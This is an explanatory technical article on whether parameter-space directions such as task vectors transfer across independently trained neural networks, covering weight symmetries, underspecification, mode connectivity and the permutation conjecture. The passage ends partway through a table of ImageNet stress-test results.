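# Whether parameter-space directions transfer across independently trained neural networks

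## What it means for a direction in weight space to transfer

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word. What it computes depends on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an optimisation algorithm changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of training examples. A random number generator sets the starting weights and usually the order of the examples, and the number that fixes these random choices is called the seed. Two runs with the same architecture, data and settings but different seeds normally end with different weights, often with almost the same loss.

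A network's weights can be treated as a single point in a space with one coordinate per weight. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) treats them this way, and uses "independently trained" only for networks that start from different random seeds under identical settings. A parameter-space direction is a vector in this space that is added to the weights to change what the network does. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower task, produces a direction called a "task vector", which is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. A direction can also be built by hand or taken from a gradient.

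Interest in whether directions transfer comes mainly from mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by examining its activations and weights. This work is slow and expensive. Suppose a researcher spends months on one image classifier and finds that moving its weights along a certain direction makes it ignore the backgrounds of photographs. If the direction has the same meaning in other classifiers, the researcher can apply the same edit to them, or use it to check whether they work in the same way, without repeating the analysis. Otherwise the finding applies only to the original classifier.

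*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two hypotheses, weak and strong universality. Under weak universality, networks trained on similar tasks learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently. Under strong universality, their internal representations also converge. The survey finds less support for the strong version, and warns that if only the weak one holds, even a complete understanding of one model may fail to generalise to others. A direction in weight space is about as fine-grained as a finding can be, so weak universality gives little reason to expect it to transfer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern, that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models.

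### Transfer as sameness of effect

A vector of weight changes, such as (1, 0), has meaning only through its effect on the network it is added to, so a definition of transfer has to compare these effects across networks.

If the weights of a network A move a small step of size e along a direction t, the output on an input x changes by about e·J_A t. Here J_A is the Jacobian of A at x, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, with one row per output and one column per weight. Multiplying it by t sums each output's derivatives, weighted by the components of t. This approximation is good only for small steps. Finding the effect of a large step requires changing the weights and running the network.

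Now take a second network B, and let s be the direction that one adds there. Transfer requires J_B s to match J_A t on the inputs of interest. Three outcomes are possible:

- Literal transfer: the match holds with s = t, the same numbers added to the same positions.
- Aligned transfer: the match holds after one rewrites t in B's coordinates, for example by renumbering its entries or flipping their signs.
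- No transfer: neither the original direction nor any such rewriting produces the match.

Aligned transfer is too easy to achieve unless the choice of s is restricted. Most networks have far more weights than a test has outputs to match, so a free search over all possible s would nearly always find one that reproduces A's change in B, at least on the inputs tested. Such a search is a small training run inside B and provides no evidence about t. The rewriting rule must therefore come from a general correspondence between the two networks, fixed without using the effect of t.

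Whether a direction transfers also depends on the choice of "inputs of interest". Two networks can respond identically to a direction on every training example but differently on a photograph from another camera, so anyone who reports that a direction transfers should specify the inputs.

### The same function in different coordinates

The smallest network in which coordinates make it hard to compare weights has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = a·b·x. Let the target be x, so that any weights with a·b = 1 give zero loss. Suppose two training runs end at A = (1, 1) and B = (−1, −1). Both networks output x for every input x.

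Adding the direction (1, 0) to each network's weights changes A to (2, 1), which computes 2x, and B to (0, −1), which computes zero. The derivatives of a·b·x with respect to a and b are b·x and a·x, so the Jacobian is (x, x) at A and (−x, −x) at B. Literal transfer fails because the same step adds x to the output of A and subtracts x from the output of B.

Yet an interpreter would find no difference between A and B. Flipping the signs of both weights turns one into the other and leaves f(x) unchanged for every x. A change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged is called a parameter symmetry. Applying the same flip to the direction turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0). Adding this to B gives (−2, −1), which computes 2x, so the direction also doubles B's output once it is expressed in B's coordinates.

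Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write a two-layer linear network as a product of weight matrices W2·W1. They point out that, for any invertible matrix g, the weights (W2·g⁻¹, g·W1) compute the same function, because g⁻¹ and g cancel. The sign flip above is the case g = −1. With g = 2, the weights (1, 1) become (½, 2), and their product is still 1. Adding the original direction (1, 0) to these weights gives (1½, 2), which triples the output instead of doubling it; the correctly rewritten direction is (½, 0). Misaligned coordinates can therefore change the strength of an effect without changing its sign, and a researcher who saw only a moderate mismatch might wrongly attribute it to a difference in what the networks had learned.

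Aligned transfer is guaranteed when B is an exact symmetric copy of A and the symmetry g acts linearly on the weights, as sign flips, renumberings and the rescaling above all do. If θ is A's weights, gθ is B's weights and t is the direction added to A, then gθ + gt = g(θ + t). Since g never changes the function, B with gt added behaves exactly like A with t added, on all inputs and at any step size. Real networks from separate runs are seldom exact copies, and researchers don't know the right g in advance. Work on pretrained models nevertheless fits the pattern. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) reports that simply adding a task vector to a different model degrades performance, while *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) recovers much of the benefit by rotating the vector into the target model's coordinates.

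### Different features behind the same training loss

The next example has no hidden coordinates. Inputs have two parts, x1 and x2, the correct answer is y = x1, and the network computes f = w1·x1 + w2·x2. In all of the training data, x1 equals x2. One run ends at A = (1, 0), which uses only x1, and another ends at B = (0, 1), which uses only x2. Both have zero training loss. We then add the direction (−1, 1) to each.

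| Network | Weights | Output on training input (1, 1) | Output on test input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A after the change | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| B after the change | (−1, 2) | 1 | −1 |

The training loss stays at zero for both networks because the outputs on the training data depend only on the sum w1 + w2, which the direction does not change. But on the test input (1, 0), where the right answer is 1, A's output falls from 1 to 0 and B's from 0 to −1.

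No symmetry maps A to B, because a symmetry preserves the output on every input, and A and B give different outputs on (1, 0). Exchanging the two weights would turn A into B, but it would also change the function. The two runs learned different functions that fit the training data equally well.

Machine-learning researchers call such a problem underspecified. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) apply the term to a training pipeline that could return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The example above is such a system, with one equation (w1 + w2 = 1) and two unknowns. Its solutions form a line that contains both A and B.

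In the table, the direction (−1, 1) lowers the output on the test input by 1 in both networks. Because f is linear in its weights, its Jacobian with respect to them is (x1, x2) whatever their values, so a direction changes the output on a given input equally in all such networks. Judged only by the change in output, (−1, 1) transfers literally, but its meaning doesn't transfer. In A, it replaces reliance on x1 with reliance on x2. B never relied on x1, so the same step leaves it with a weight of −1 on x1 and doubles its weight on x2. "Switches the network from x1 to x2" is therefore true of the direction only in A. A matching change in output is necessary for a shared meaning, but an interpreter also has to know what each network was doing before the step.

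With one more weight, the same direction can change the two networks' outputs by different amounts. Let f = a·(w1·x1 + w2·x2), with a = 1 in both networks and the other weights as before, and consider the direction that raises a by 1. On the training input (1, 1), both outputs go from 1 to 2. The direction appears to have the same effect in both networks, doubling the output, and no test on training data would show a difference. On (1, 0), however, A's output goes from 1 to 2 while B's stays at 0, because the direction amplifies whichever feature the network uses, which is x1 in A and x2 in B.

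Zhao and colleagues call a symmetry functional if it preserves the output on all inputs, and data-dependent if it preserves the output only on a given set of examples. Sliding along (−1, 1) preserves the output only on the training set. An alignment method that checks its matches on training data alone could therefore slide A into B and report a perfect match, erasing a difference that an interpreter would want to know about. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly points out that several explanations can fit the observed data equally well but diverge arbitrarily on unseen data.

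Exactly equal input features are artificial, but nearly equal ones are common. D'Amour and colleagues give an example from medical genetics, where models predict a trait from many genetic variants. The variants come in clusters so strongly correlated that it is hard to tell from the data which one is causal. The team built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using a different set of representatives, one from each cluster. The predictors performed similarly on the mostly British population that supplied the training data. Their performance varied far more on a "non-British" test population and was only weakly correlated with their performance on the first (a rank correlation of 0.135). Because the team varied the representatives deliberately, the experiment shows how much predictors can differ while performing similarly on the training population, not how much two ordinary training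 runs would differ.

D'Amour and colleagues' simulated epidemic includes the influence of the starting point. The model has two unknowns, a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D, but early in an outbreak the case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. A transmission rate of 0.5 with a period of 5 days gives growth of 0.3 per day, as does a rate of 0.4 with a period of 10 days. Two of their fits matched the observed cases identically but predicted peaks of infection orders of magnitude apart. The fit that the optimisation returned depended on the starting value of D, which plays the same role as the seed in a neural network.

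*Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) describes a search for high-performing neural networks with different interpretations on METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset. The search produced three networks whose important genes had no overlap with those of ten baseline runs. Again, the method was designed to find differences, but the result still shows that a list of important genes from one good model can't be treated as a property of the disease.

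Underspecification is different from learning the wrong thing. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around lesions they think are cancerous. If these marks improve predictions on the training distribution, training favors using them in every run, and a direction that suppresses the network's response to ink might transfer very well. Successful transfer is evidence that networks share a feature, but that feature may be a bad one to rely on.

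### What counts as the same mechanism

So far we have used "relies on x1" without defining it precisely. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) defines it with an experiment. It treats the data as generated from independent attributes, such as an object's shape and the background behind it. The experiment is to intervene on one attribute, keep the label fixed, and check whether the loss rises. If it does not, the network is invariant to that attribute. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions.

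The test classifies the examples above correctly. In the two-feature problem, A is invariant to changes in x2 and B to changes in x1, so they are dissimilar even though their training losses are equal. In the a·b·x problem, the networks compute the same function, so they share all their invariances. In practice, someone has to think of an attribute before testing it, which is easy with shape and background but much harder with text.

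The test also considers only inputs and outputs. A mechanism in the fuller sense includes the input features a network relies on and the internal steps by which it combines them, and two networks can use the same features but combine them differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one element at a time) trained to track whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy. The experimenters then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the running answer. They tested each set by copying in its activations from another input and checking whether that input's answer came with them. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Renumbering the units cannot change the size of this set, so the networks differ in more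 than how their units are labeled. They are also unlikely to differ in the input features they use, since the answer depends on every digit.

Barez and colleagues, like much of the interpretability literature, use "feature" for a structure in a network's activations that corresponds to a concept. An input feature, such as x1 or the background of a photograph, is instead a property of the data. Two networks may use the same input feature but represent it with quite different internal structures.

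### Directions that change nothing

Directions with little or no effect on the output can inflate the results of a transfer test. In the a·b·x example, a step of size e from A = (1, 1) along (1, −1) gives (1 + e)(1 − e)·x = (1 − e²)·x. With e = 0.01, the output falls by one part in ten thousand, and the first-order change given by the Jacobian is exactly zero. The same is true at B. The direction therefore meets the definition of literal transfer, but the result is uninformative because the step barely changes the output at either point.

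Trained networks have many weight-space directions that barely affect their predictions on inputs like those they were trained on. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, trained a small network with 4,810 weights to recognise handwritten digits and computed how its final weights depend on its initial ones. Along about 3,000 independent directions, a small change to the initial weights remained almost the same after training. Changing the trained weights along these directions barely affected predictions on test images, but on images of white noise it had roughly as large an effect as changing them along other directions. Whether a direction affects predictions therefore depends on the inputs, as does whether it transfers.

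Belrose and Scherlis also compared runs from different random initialisations. The subspaces spanned by these inert directions overlapped much more than random subspaces of the same size would, even without alignment. Independently trained networks therefore do share something in their original coordinates, though it is modest. The overlap persisted when the training labels were shuffled, which suggests that it comes from the images and not from anything the networks learned about digits. Changing a weight that multiplies a pixel which is blank in every image has no effect, whatever the seed, so a direction made of such weights will pass a careless transfer test between any two networks. A careful test also reports how large the effect was in A and how often a random direction would have done as well. The experiment used a very small network, a limitation Belrose and Scherlis acknowledge.

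Moving a network's weights in a direction that hardly changes its outputs may still change its internal dynamics. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds directions along which a trained network's outputs on a fixed set of probe inputs hardly change, takes a small step along them, corrects any drift in the outputs, and repeats. The paper applies this method to recurrent networks of 64 units that had learned to remember three binary values. The original networks held each of the eight possible memories as a stable resting point of the hidden state. After an undirected walk, these resting points were gone and the hidden state kept drifting within one of eight separate regions, while the task loss stayed below 0.01. Such walks changed a network's representation about as much as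 representations differ between independently trained networks. Steering the walk towards greater changes in the dynamics produced a network that solved the task as before but lost its memories over long stretches without input.

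## What the mathematics allows

Researchers know the parameter symmetries of common architectures well, and each symmetry comes with a rule for converting directions between the networks it relates. They know much less about whether these symmetries relate separately trained networks, and they have proofs only for simple cases.

### Reordering neurons

A typical layer l multiplies the previous layer's outputs x_(l−1) by a weight matrix W_l, adds a bias vector b_l and applies an activation function σ to each result, giving x_l = σ(W_l x_(l−1) + b_l). A popular activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Since σ acts on every neuron in the same way, reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change the network's function, as long as each neuron keeps its bias and its incoming and outgoing weights.

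If a permutation matrix P_l reorders the neurons of layer l, then W_l becomes P_l W_l P_(l−1)ᵀ and b_l becomes P_l b_l. The factor P_(l−1)ᵀ reorders the columns of W_l to match the layer below. The network's inputs and final outputs keep their order. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count roughly 10^3500 such reorderings for a network with three layers of 512 neurons.

Directions follow the same rule. Suppose fine-tuning adds t_l to W_l. Multiplying out the reordered sum gives

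P_l (W_l + t_l) P_(l−1)ᵀ = P_l W_l P_(l−1)ᵀ + P_l t_l P_(l−1)ᵀ,

so t_l becomes P_l t_l P_(l−1)ᵀ.

In a small example, networks A and B each have two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs, and both return ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2). In A, neuron 1 computes ReLU(x1) for the first output and neuron 2 computes ReLU(x2) for the second. In B, the neurons have the opposite roles. Adding 1 to the weight from x1 into neuron 1 doubles A's first output. In B, the same step changes the second output to ReLU(x1 + x2) and leaves the first output unchanged. The rule moves the added 1 to the weight from x1 into neuron 2, which doubles B's first output. For real networks, matching algorithms have to estimate P_l.

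### Rescalings and rotations

Permutations form a finite set, but other symmetries come in continuous families. The table lists the main continuous symmetries. A direction t changes by the same formula as the weights W, with t in place of W. A token's vector is written as a row in the attention entries and as a column in the others.

| Part of the network | Weights become | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
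| Neuron order | P_l W_l P_(l−1)ᵀ | any permutation in each hidden layer |
| Two layers with ReLU between them | D W1 and W2 D⁻¹ | D diagonal, with positive entries |
| Queries and keys of an attention head | W_Q Uᵀ and W_K U⁻¹ | U invertible |
| Values and outputs of an attention head | W_V Vᵀ and W_O V⁻¹ | V invertible |
| Residual stream | W_in Rᵀ and R W_out | one rotation or reflection R for the whole network |

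Rescaling works because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so one can double the weights into a neuron and halve the weights out of it without changing the network's output. Zhao and colleagues note that tanh allows sign flips instead, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

Gradients do not follow the formula in the table when the symmetry is a rescaling. In the network a·b·x from the previous section, moving from (1, 1) to the equivalent weights (½, 2) halves a direction along a but doubles the derivative of the output with respect to a, which is b·x. Steps based on each network's own gradient will therefore be mismatched even if one network is an exact rescaled copy of the other. Permutations and rotations do not cause this mismatch, because they change gradients and updates in the same way.

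Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, combines information from different positions in a text. Each attention layer contains several heads. A head scores a pair of positions by multiplying a "query" vector from one by a "key" vector from the other, and the query and key weights affect the score only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q with W_Q U and W_K with W_K U⁻ᵀ, for any invertible matrix U, therefore leaves the score unchanged. The value and output matrices, which carry the content, can be changed in the same way using another invertible matrix V. Reordering the heads also preserves the layer's function. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) restate an earlier theorem that, for almost all weights, two attention layers that compute the same function on every input differ only by these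 changes.

Many current models use rotary position encoding, which inserts a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ that depends on the distance between the two positions. U then cancels only if it commutes with all these rotations. Tran and colleagues prove that such a U can only rotate and rescale within each pair of coordinates. For a head of width 64, this reduces the number of free entries in U from 4,096 to 64. Rotary encoding therefore removes most of the ambiguity from the query and key coordinates, which should make directions in those matrices easier to compare across networks. It does not reduce the ambiguity in the value and output matrices.

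Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, has a similar ambiguity in how it represents an update. It writes the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, and Zhao and colleagues point out that inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the product unchanged. Two LoRA runs can therefore make the same update with quite different factors, so a comparison should use the product.

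The residual stream is the running sum that every transformer layer reads and adds to. Rotating it by a matrix R can leave the network's function unchanged, because the matrices that write to the stream can apply R and those that read from it can undo R. The only obstacle to this symmetry is the normalisation step before each layer. RMSNorm, a common version, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation preserves. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ, which breaks the symmetry, but γ can be folded into the next weight matrix by replacing W with W·diag(γ). *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses this step to expose the rotation. LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the mean, so it treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning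 for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm as RMSNorm applied to centred vectors, which restores the symmetry. It also allows R to be a tall matrix with orthonormal columns, so that a narrow residual stream fits inside a wider one and networks of different widths can compute the same function.

*ARO* (2026) stresses that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share a single rotation R. For a stream of width 4,096, R has about 8.4 million free parameters, but once it is known for one layer it is known for all of them. Folding the gains γ into the weights W also affects how a fine-tuning direction should be computed. If fine-tuning changes W by t and γ by δ, the folded matrix changes by t·diag(γ) + W·diag(δ) + t·diag(δ). Because the last term is a product of the two changes, the direction should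 be computed by folding the gains into the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model and then subtracting, rather than by folding the difference.

### The permutation conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, made a bold conjecture about how far permutations account for the differences between separately trained networks. They considered the straight line between two sets of weights θ1 and θ2 and defined the loss barrier as the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

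L(αθ1 + (1−α)θ2) − [αL(θ1) + (1−α)L(θ2)],

where L is the loss. The networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero.

Informally, the conjecture is that most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, belong to a set in which permutations can remove the barrier between any two solutions. The formal version is that there is a width h such that every network at least that wide has a set S of solutions and a rule Q that assigns a permutation to each member of S. For any θ1 and θ2 in S, applying Q(θ1) to θ1 leaves almost no barrier between the result and θ2. With high probability, the solution SGD finds is in S.

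Here the permutation depends on θ1 alone, so the same permutation must work for every possible partner. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, observe that others often misquote the conjecture as a weaker claim, in which each pair of networks may have its own permutation. They call this weak linear connectivity. Under strong linear connectivity, each network has one permutation that connects it to all the others at once. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues judged that the existing experiments supported only the weak form, and only for sufficiently wide networks.

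If the strong form holds, a direction written once in a common coordinate system can be used in every network. If only the weak form holds, each new pair of networks must be aligned separately, and carrying a direction straight from A to C may give a different result from carrying it through B. An update also depends on the weights both before and after it, and a permutation that aligns the finished networks may not align the earlier ones. Sharma and colleagues define an intermediate property for this case, in which one permutation connects two training runs at each step.

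The conjecture does not account for rescaling, so it would fail for arbitrary solutions. In the network a·b·x with target x, the weights (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both give zero loss, but their midpoint (5.05, 5.05) multiplies the input by 25.5. Entezari and colleagues argue that SGD seldom reaches such solutions because it tends to balance the sizes of adjacent weights, but that it is equally likely to reach any permutation of a solution.

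Much less has been proved than conjectured. Entezari and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for randomly initialised, untrained ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For inputs with d coordinates, their bound on the gap between the interpolated network's output and the interpolated outputs shrinks with width h roughly as h^(−1/(2d+4)). For images of 784 pixels, halving the bound requires a network 2^1572 times as wide.

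*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) proves a theorem about two networks with one hidden layer, initialized independently from the same distribution and trained with SGD for the same length of time. If the networks are wide enough and the SGD steps are small enough, then with high probability some permutation of one network's hidden neurons makes the interpolated network's output close to the interpolation of the two networks' outputs. The error and the probability of failure can be made as small as desired with wider networks and smaller steps. The assumptions include a bounded activation function such as the sigmoid, which excludes ReLU, although the paper mentions that a weaker condition would suffice.

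The proof works because neurons in a very wide layer evolve almost independently, like samples from a distribution that changes in the same way whatever the seed. With enough samples, nearly every neuron in A has a close match in B, and the permutation pairs them up. In this limit, the seed affects little more than the order of the neurons, so directions should transfer well after alignment. For deeper networks, the paper assumes that the neurons' weights are independent and leaves open whether this remains true after training. At finite widths, adding neurons can also raise the barrier. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu study two-layer ReLU networks trained to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, and find that the barrier remaining after permutation falls, rises and then falls again as width grows, a pattern known as double descent.

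### A pair of networks that no permutation connects

An appendix to *Git Re-Basin* gives a counterexample to the idea that permutation connects all good solutions. The inputs are points in the square where x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1. The label is 1 if x1 is below 0 and x2 is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The networks have two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons and predict 1 when their output is at least zero. Writing h1 and h2 for the outputs of the first hidden layer, they compute:

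| Layer | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | h1 = ReLU(1 − x1), h2 = ReLU(−x2) | h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x2 + 1) |
| Second hidden layer | ReLU(1 − h1), ReLU(h2) | ReLU(h1), ReLU(1 − h2) |
| Output | minus the sum of the two | minus the sum of the two |

Inside the square, 1 − x1 is never negative, so A's first layer passes this value on unchanged and its second layer turns it into ReLU(x1). A therefore tests x2 in its first layer and x1 in its second, while B tests them in the reverse order. Both networks output −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x2) there, which is zero where the label is 1 and negative where it is 0. Outside the square their outputs differ. At (2, 1), for example, A outputs −1 and B outputs −2, so no functional symmetry can relate them.

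The units in each hidden layer can be ordered in two ways, so there are four ways to permute B. In two of them, the first-layer weights of A and B cancel at the midpoint, and the averaged network predicts 0 everywhere. In the other two, the averaged network depends only on x2 − x1 and predicts 1 whenever x2 is at least x1. In all four cases, the averaged network misclassifies a quarter of the square, although A and B make no mistakes.

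Directions also fail to transfer. Adding 0.1 to the bias of the second neuron in the first layer raises the minimum x2 for predicting 1 to 0.1 in A but lowers it to −0.1 in B. Making the change to B's first neuron instead affects the test on x1. Subtracting 0.1 from the second neuron's bias in B would reproduce the change in A, but neither a permutation nor a positive rescaling can reverse the sign. The networks differ in the order of their internal steps. Both rely on the same two input features, so underspecification of the features does not explain the failure.

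Ainsworth and colleagues do not think this refutes the conjecture, because they set the weights by hand and the conjecture concerns only solutions that SGD is likely to find. They call the restriction to SGD "load-bearing". They also believe that one could embed the same trick in larger networks. If so, width alone would not rule out such pairs. Some property of training would have to make them unlikely, and the paper does not identify that property.

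### The Rashomon ridge

Requiring a straight low-loss path between two networks after permutation may be too strict a test, because they could share a mechanism even if the only low-loss path between them is curved. *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*, a 2022 proposal from a research sprint of a week and a half, applies this idea to the "Rashomon set", the set of models that fit the data equally well. It argues that networks with far more weights than they need have many directions in which the weights can change without raising the loss, and that these plausibly link all optimal networks into one connected ridge. According to the proposal, small steps along the ridge could not replace a network's internal mechanism without raising the loss, because the networks in between would be hybrids that don't work. All networks on the ridge should then share a "skeleton", a subnetwork of the weights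 that matter, and interpreting one skeleton would explain them all.

The team tested this by training two image classifiers with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, then deleting the weights that became very small. They compared the classifiers' predictions on handwritten digits, which neither had seen in training. The predictions did not converge as the networks became sparser, and the team concluded that at least one premise was wrong. The experiment could not show which one, because agreement on digits is only an indirect measure of shared internal mechanisms.

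The optimal networks do not always form a connected set, and small networks provide counterexamples. A network with two hidden neurons that returns ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2) has no spare capacity in either neuron, so the two cannot gradually exchange roles without raising the loss. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) show that the zero-loss solutions of an l-layer linear network with square, invertible weight matrices form 2^(l−1) separate pieces. With two layers of one weight each, the solutions to a·b = 1 form the two branches of a hyperbola, one through (1, 1) and the other through (−1, −1). If each hidden layer has at least two neurons, permuting the neurons can move any solution onto the same piece as any other.

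A third hidden neuron is enough to reconnect the ReLU solutions. At the start, neuron 1 handles x1, neuron 2 handles x2, and neuron 3 has outgoing weights of zero. The exchange takes three moves:

1. Set neuron 3 to compute ReLU(x2), which has no effect yet, and gradually shift the outgoing weight from neuron 2 to neuron 3.
2. Neuron 2 is now idle. Set it to compute ReLU(x1) and shift the outgoing weight from neuron 1 to neuron 2.
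3. Set neuron 1 to compute ReLU(x2) and shift the outgoing weight from neuron 3 to neuron 1.

During each shift, two neurons compute the same thing and their outgoing weights add up to 1, so the network's function never changes. Entezari and colleagues report that Şimşek and co-workers proved a similar general result in 2021, in which one extra neuron per layer joins the permuted copies of a minimal network's solutions into a single set. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) cites a theorem that covers all solutions. With n training examples, a single layer of n + 1 neurons is enough to connect all the weights below any given training loss. For 50,000 training images, that layer would have 50,001 neurons. Theorems of this kind allow the connecting paths to curve. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) proves one for networks with a single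 hidden layer and states that it makes no claim about straight paths.

The ridge may well be connected in wide networks, but that doesn't imply a shared skeleton. In the three-neuron example, the two ends use the same mechanism because they are permuted copies, whether or not a path connects them. The same construction also joins networks that are not copies. Let M and N be any two networks that give exactly the right answers on the training data. A network twice as wide can hold M in one half and leave the other half idle. Changing the idle half's internal weights into those of N doesn't affect the output. The output can then be shifted from M to N, so that the network computes (1−p)·M(x) + p·N(x) as p rises from 0 to 1. M and N agree on the training data, so the loss stays at zero throughout. Such a path exists whatever M and N do internally, so its existence is not evidence either way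 about whether they share a mechanism.

*Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge* considers "multi-skeletal" networks in a footnote, but argues that an optimal network could not have a spare second skeleton, because it would already have used it to reduce the loss. This argument fails when the loss is already zero. A commenter on the post also pointed out that the second skeleton need not exist at the start, because it can be built from unused neurons along the path. Such a path can connect two networks even though SGD would rarely land on its halfway state.

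The argument fails even when the path is straight. In the two-feature problem of the previous section, x1 equals x2 in all the training data. Every point (1−p, p) on the line from A = (1, 0) to B = (0, 1) has zero training loss, because a mixture of two predictors that fit the training data also fits it. Yet along this line the network gradually shifts from relying on x1 to relying on x2.

### Free directions and the local learning coefficient

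Directions along which the loss stays constant are called degenerate, and symmetries produce many of them. In an attention head without rotary encoding, for any square matrix Z and small number e, adding e·W_Q Zᵀ to W_Q and −e·W_K Z to W_K leaves the attention scores unchanged to first order, because this change matches the symmetry with U = I + eZ to first order. For a head of width 64, this gives 4,096 free directions in the queries and keys alone. These directions have no functional meaning to transfer, since moving along the symmetry changes the weights but not the function they compute. An interpreter can therefore ignore any component of an update that lies along them, and a mismatch in that component between two networks is no sign that the networks differ in function.

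Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how degenerate a solution is. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which is defined by the volume of weights in a small region around the solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume falls roughly as ε^λ. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, then w must lie within √ε of zero, so λ = ½. With d weights and a loss that curves upwards in every direction, λ = d/2, and each completely flat direction lowers it by ½. The network a·b·x has two weights, but λ is ½ at a = b = 1 because the loss depends only on their product.

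Counting flat directions one at a time can give the wrong λ. Suppose a spare neuron has an incoming weight u = 0 and an outgoing weight v = 0, and the loss grows as (u·v)². Changing either weight alone leaves the loss unchanged, but changing both raises it. All the second derivatives are zero at this point, which would suggest λ = 0, but the volume gives λ = ½. For transfer, this means a direction with no effect in the trained network may have an effect once another weight is edited.

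A linear symmetry multiplies all these volumes by the same constant, so networks that are exact symmetric copies have the same λ. We can therefore rule out exact copies when λ differs, but can conclude very little when it is the same. In the two-feature problem, for example, λ is ½ at both A and B, though they rely on different features.

A coefficient calculated from the training loss also cannot distinguish a symmetry from the direction (−1, 1), which separates A from B. Discarding every direction that is flat on the training data would therefore remove the evidence of underspecification along with the redundant coordinates. Methods that split a network's weights into one component per mechanism carry the same risk.

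### Which solutions training finds

Training may reach only a small part of a large set of low-loss solutions. In the two-feature problem, the initial weights determine which solution it reaches. Because x1 = x2 in the training data, the loss always has the same derivative with respect to w1 and w2. Gradient descent therefore changes both weights by equal amounts, so their difference, c = w1 − w2, stays at its initial value. Training ends at w1 = (1 + c)/2 and w2 = (1 − c)/2.

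If the initial weights are random numbers of typical size 0.01, every run ends very close to (½, ½). The problem is as underspecified as before, but a direction has nearly the same meaning in every network. With initial weights of typical size 1, some runs rely mainly on x1, others mainly on x2, and some give one feature a negative weight. The data, the architecture and the set of perfect solutions are the same in both cases. For deep nonlinear networks, theorists have no comparable formula for predicting which features a run will use, so researchers have to train many networks on data that can be fitted using different features and test which ones each network relies on.

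## Experiments in which several input features would do the job

To find out which of several sufficient features a network relies on, researchers train many networks with the same pipeline and compare them on inputs where the features disagree. Held-out data from the training distribution can't show this, because the features agree there too.

### Changing only the seed

D'Amour and colleagues compared retrained copies of image classifiers, medical models and language models. They trained each model several times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed, and confirmed that the copies performed about equally well on held-out data. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour, such as corrupted photographs, patients from one group, or sentences that differ in a single word. The training pipeline does not determine a behaviour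 if the copies' scores vary much more on the stress test than on held-out data, and if held-out accuracy does not predict which copies do well on the stress test.

Their image experiments used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, from different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from one pretrained checkpoint, so these copies were not independently trained. The table shows each group's mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

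| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
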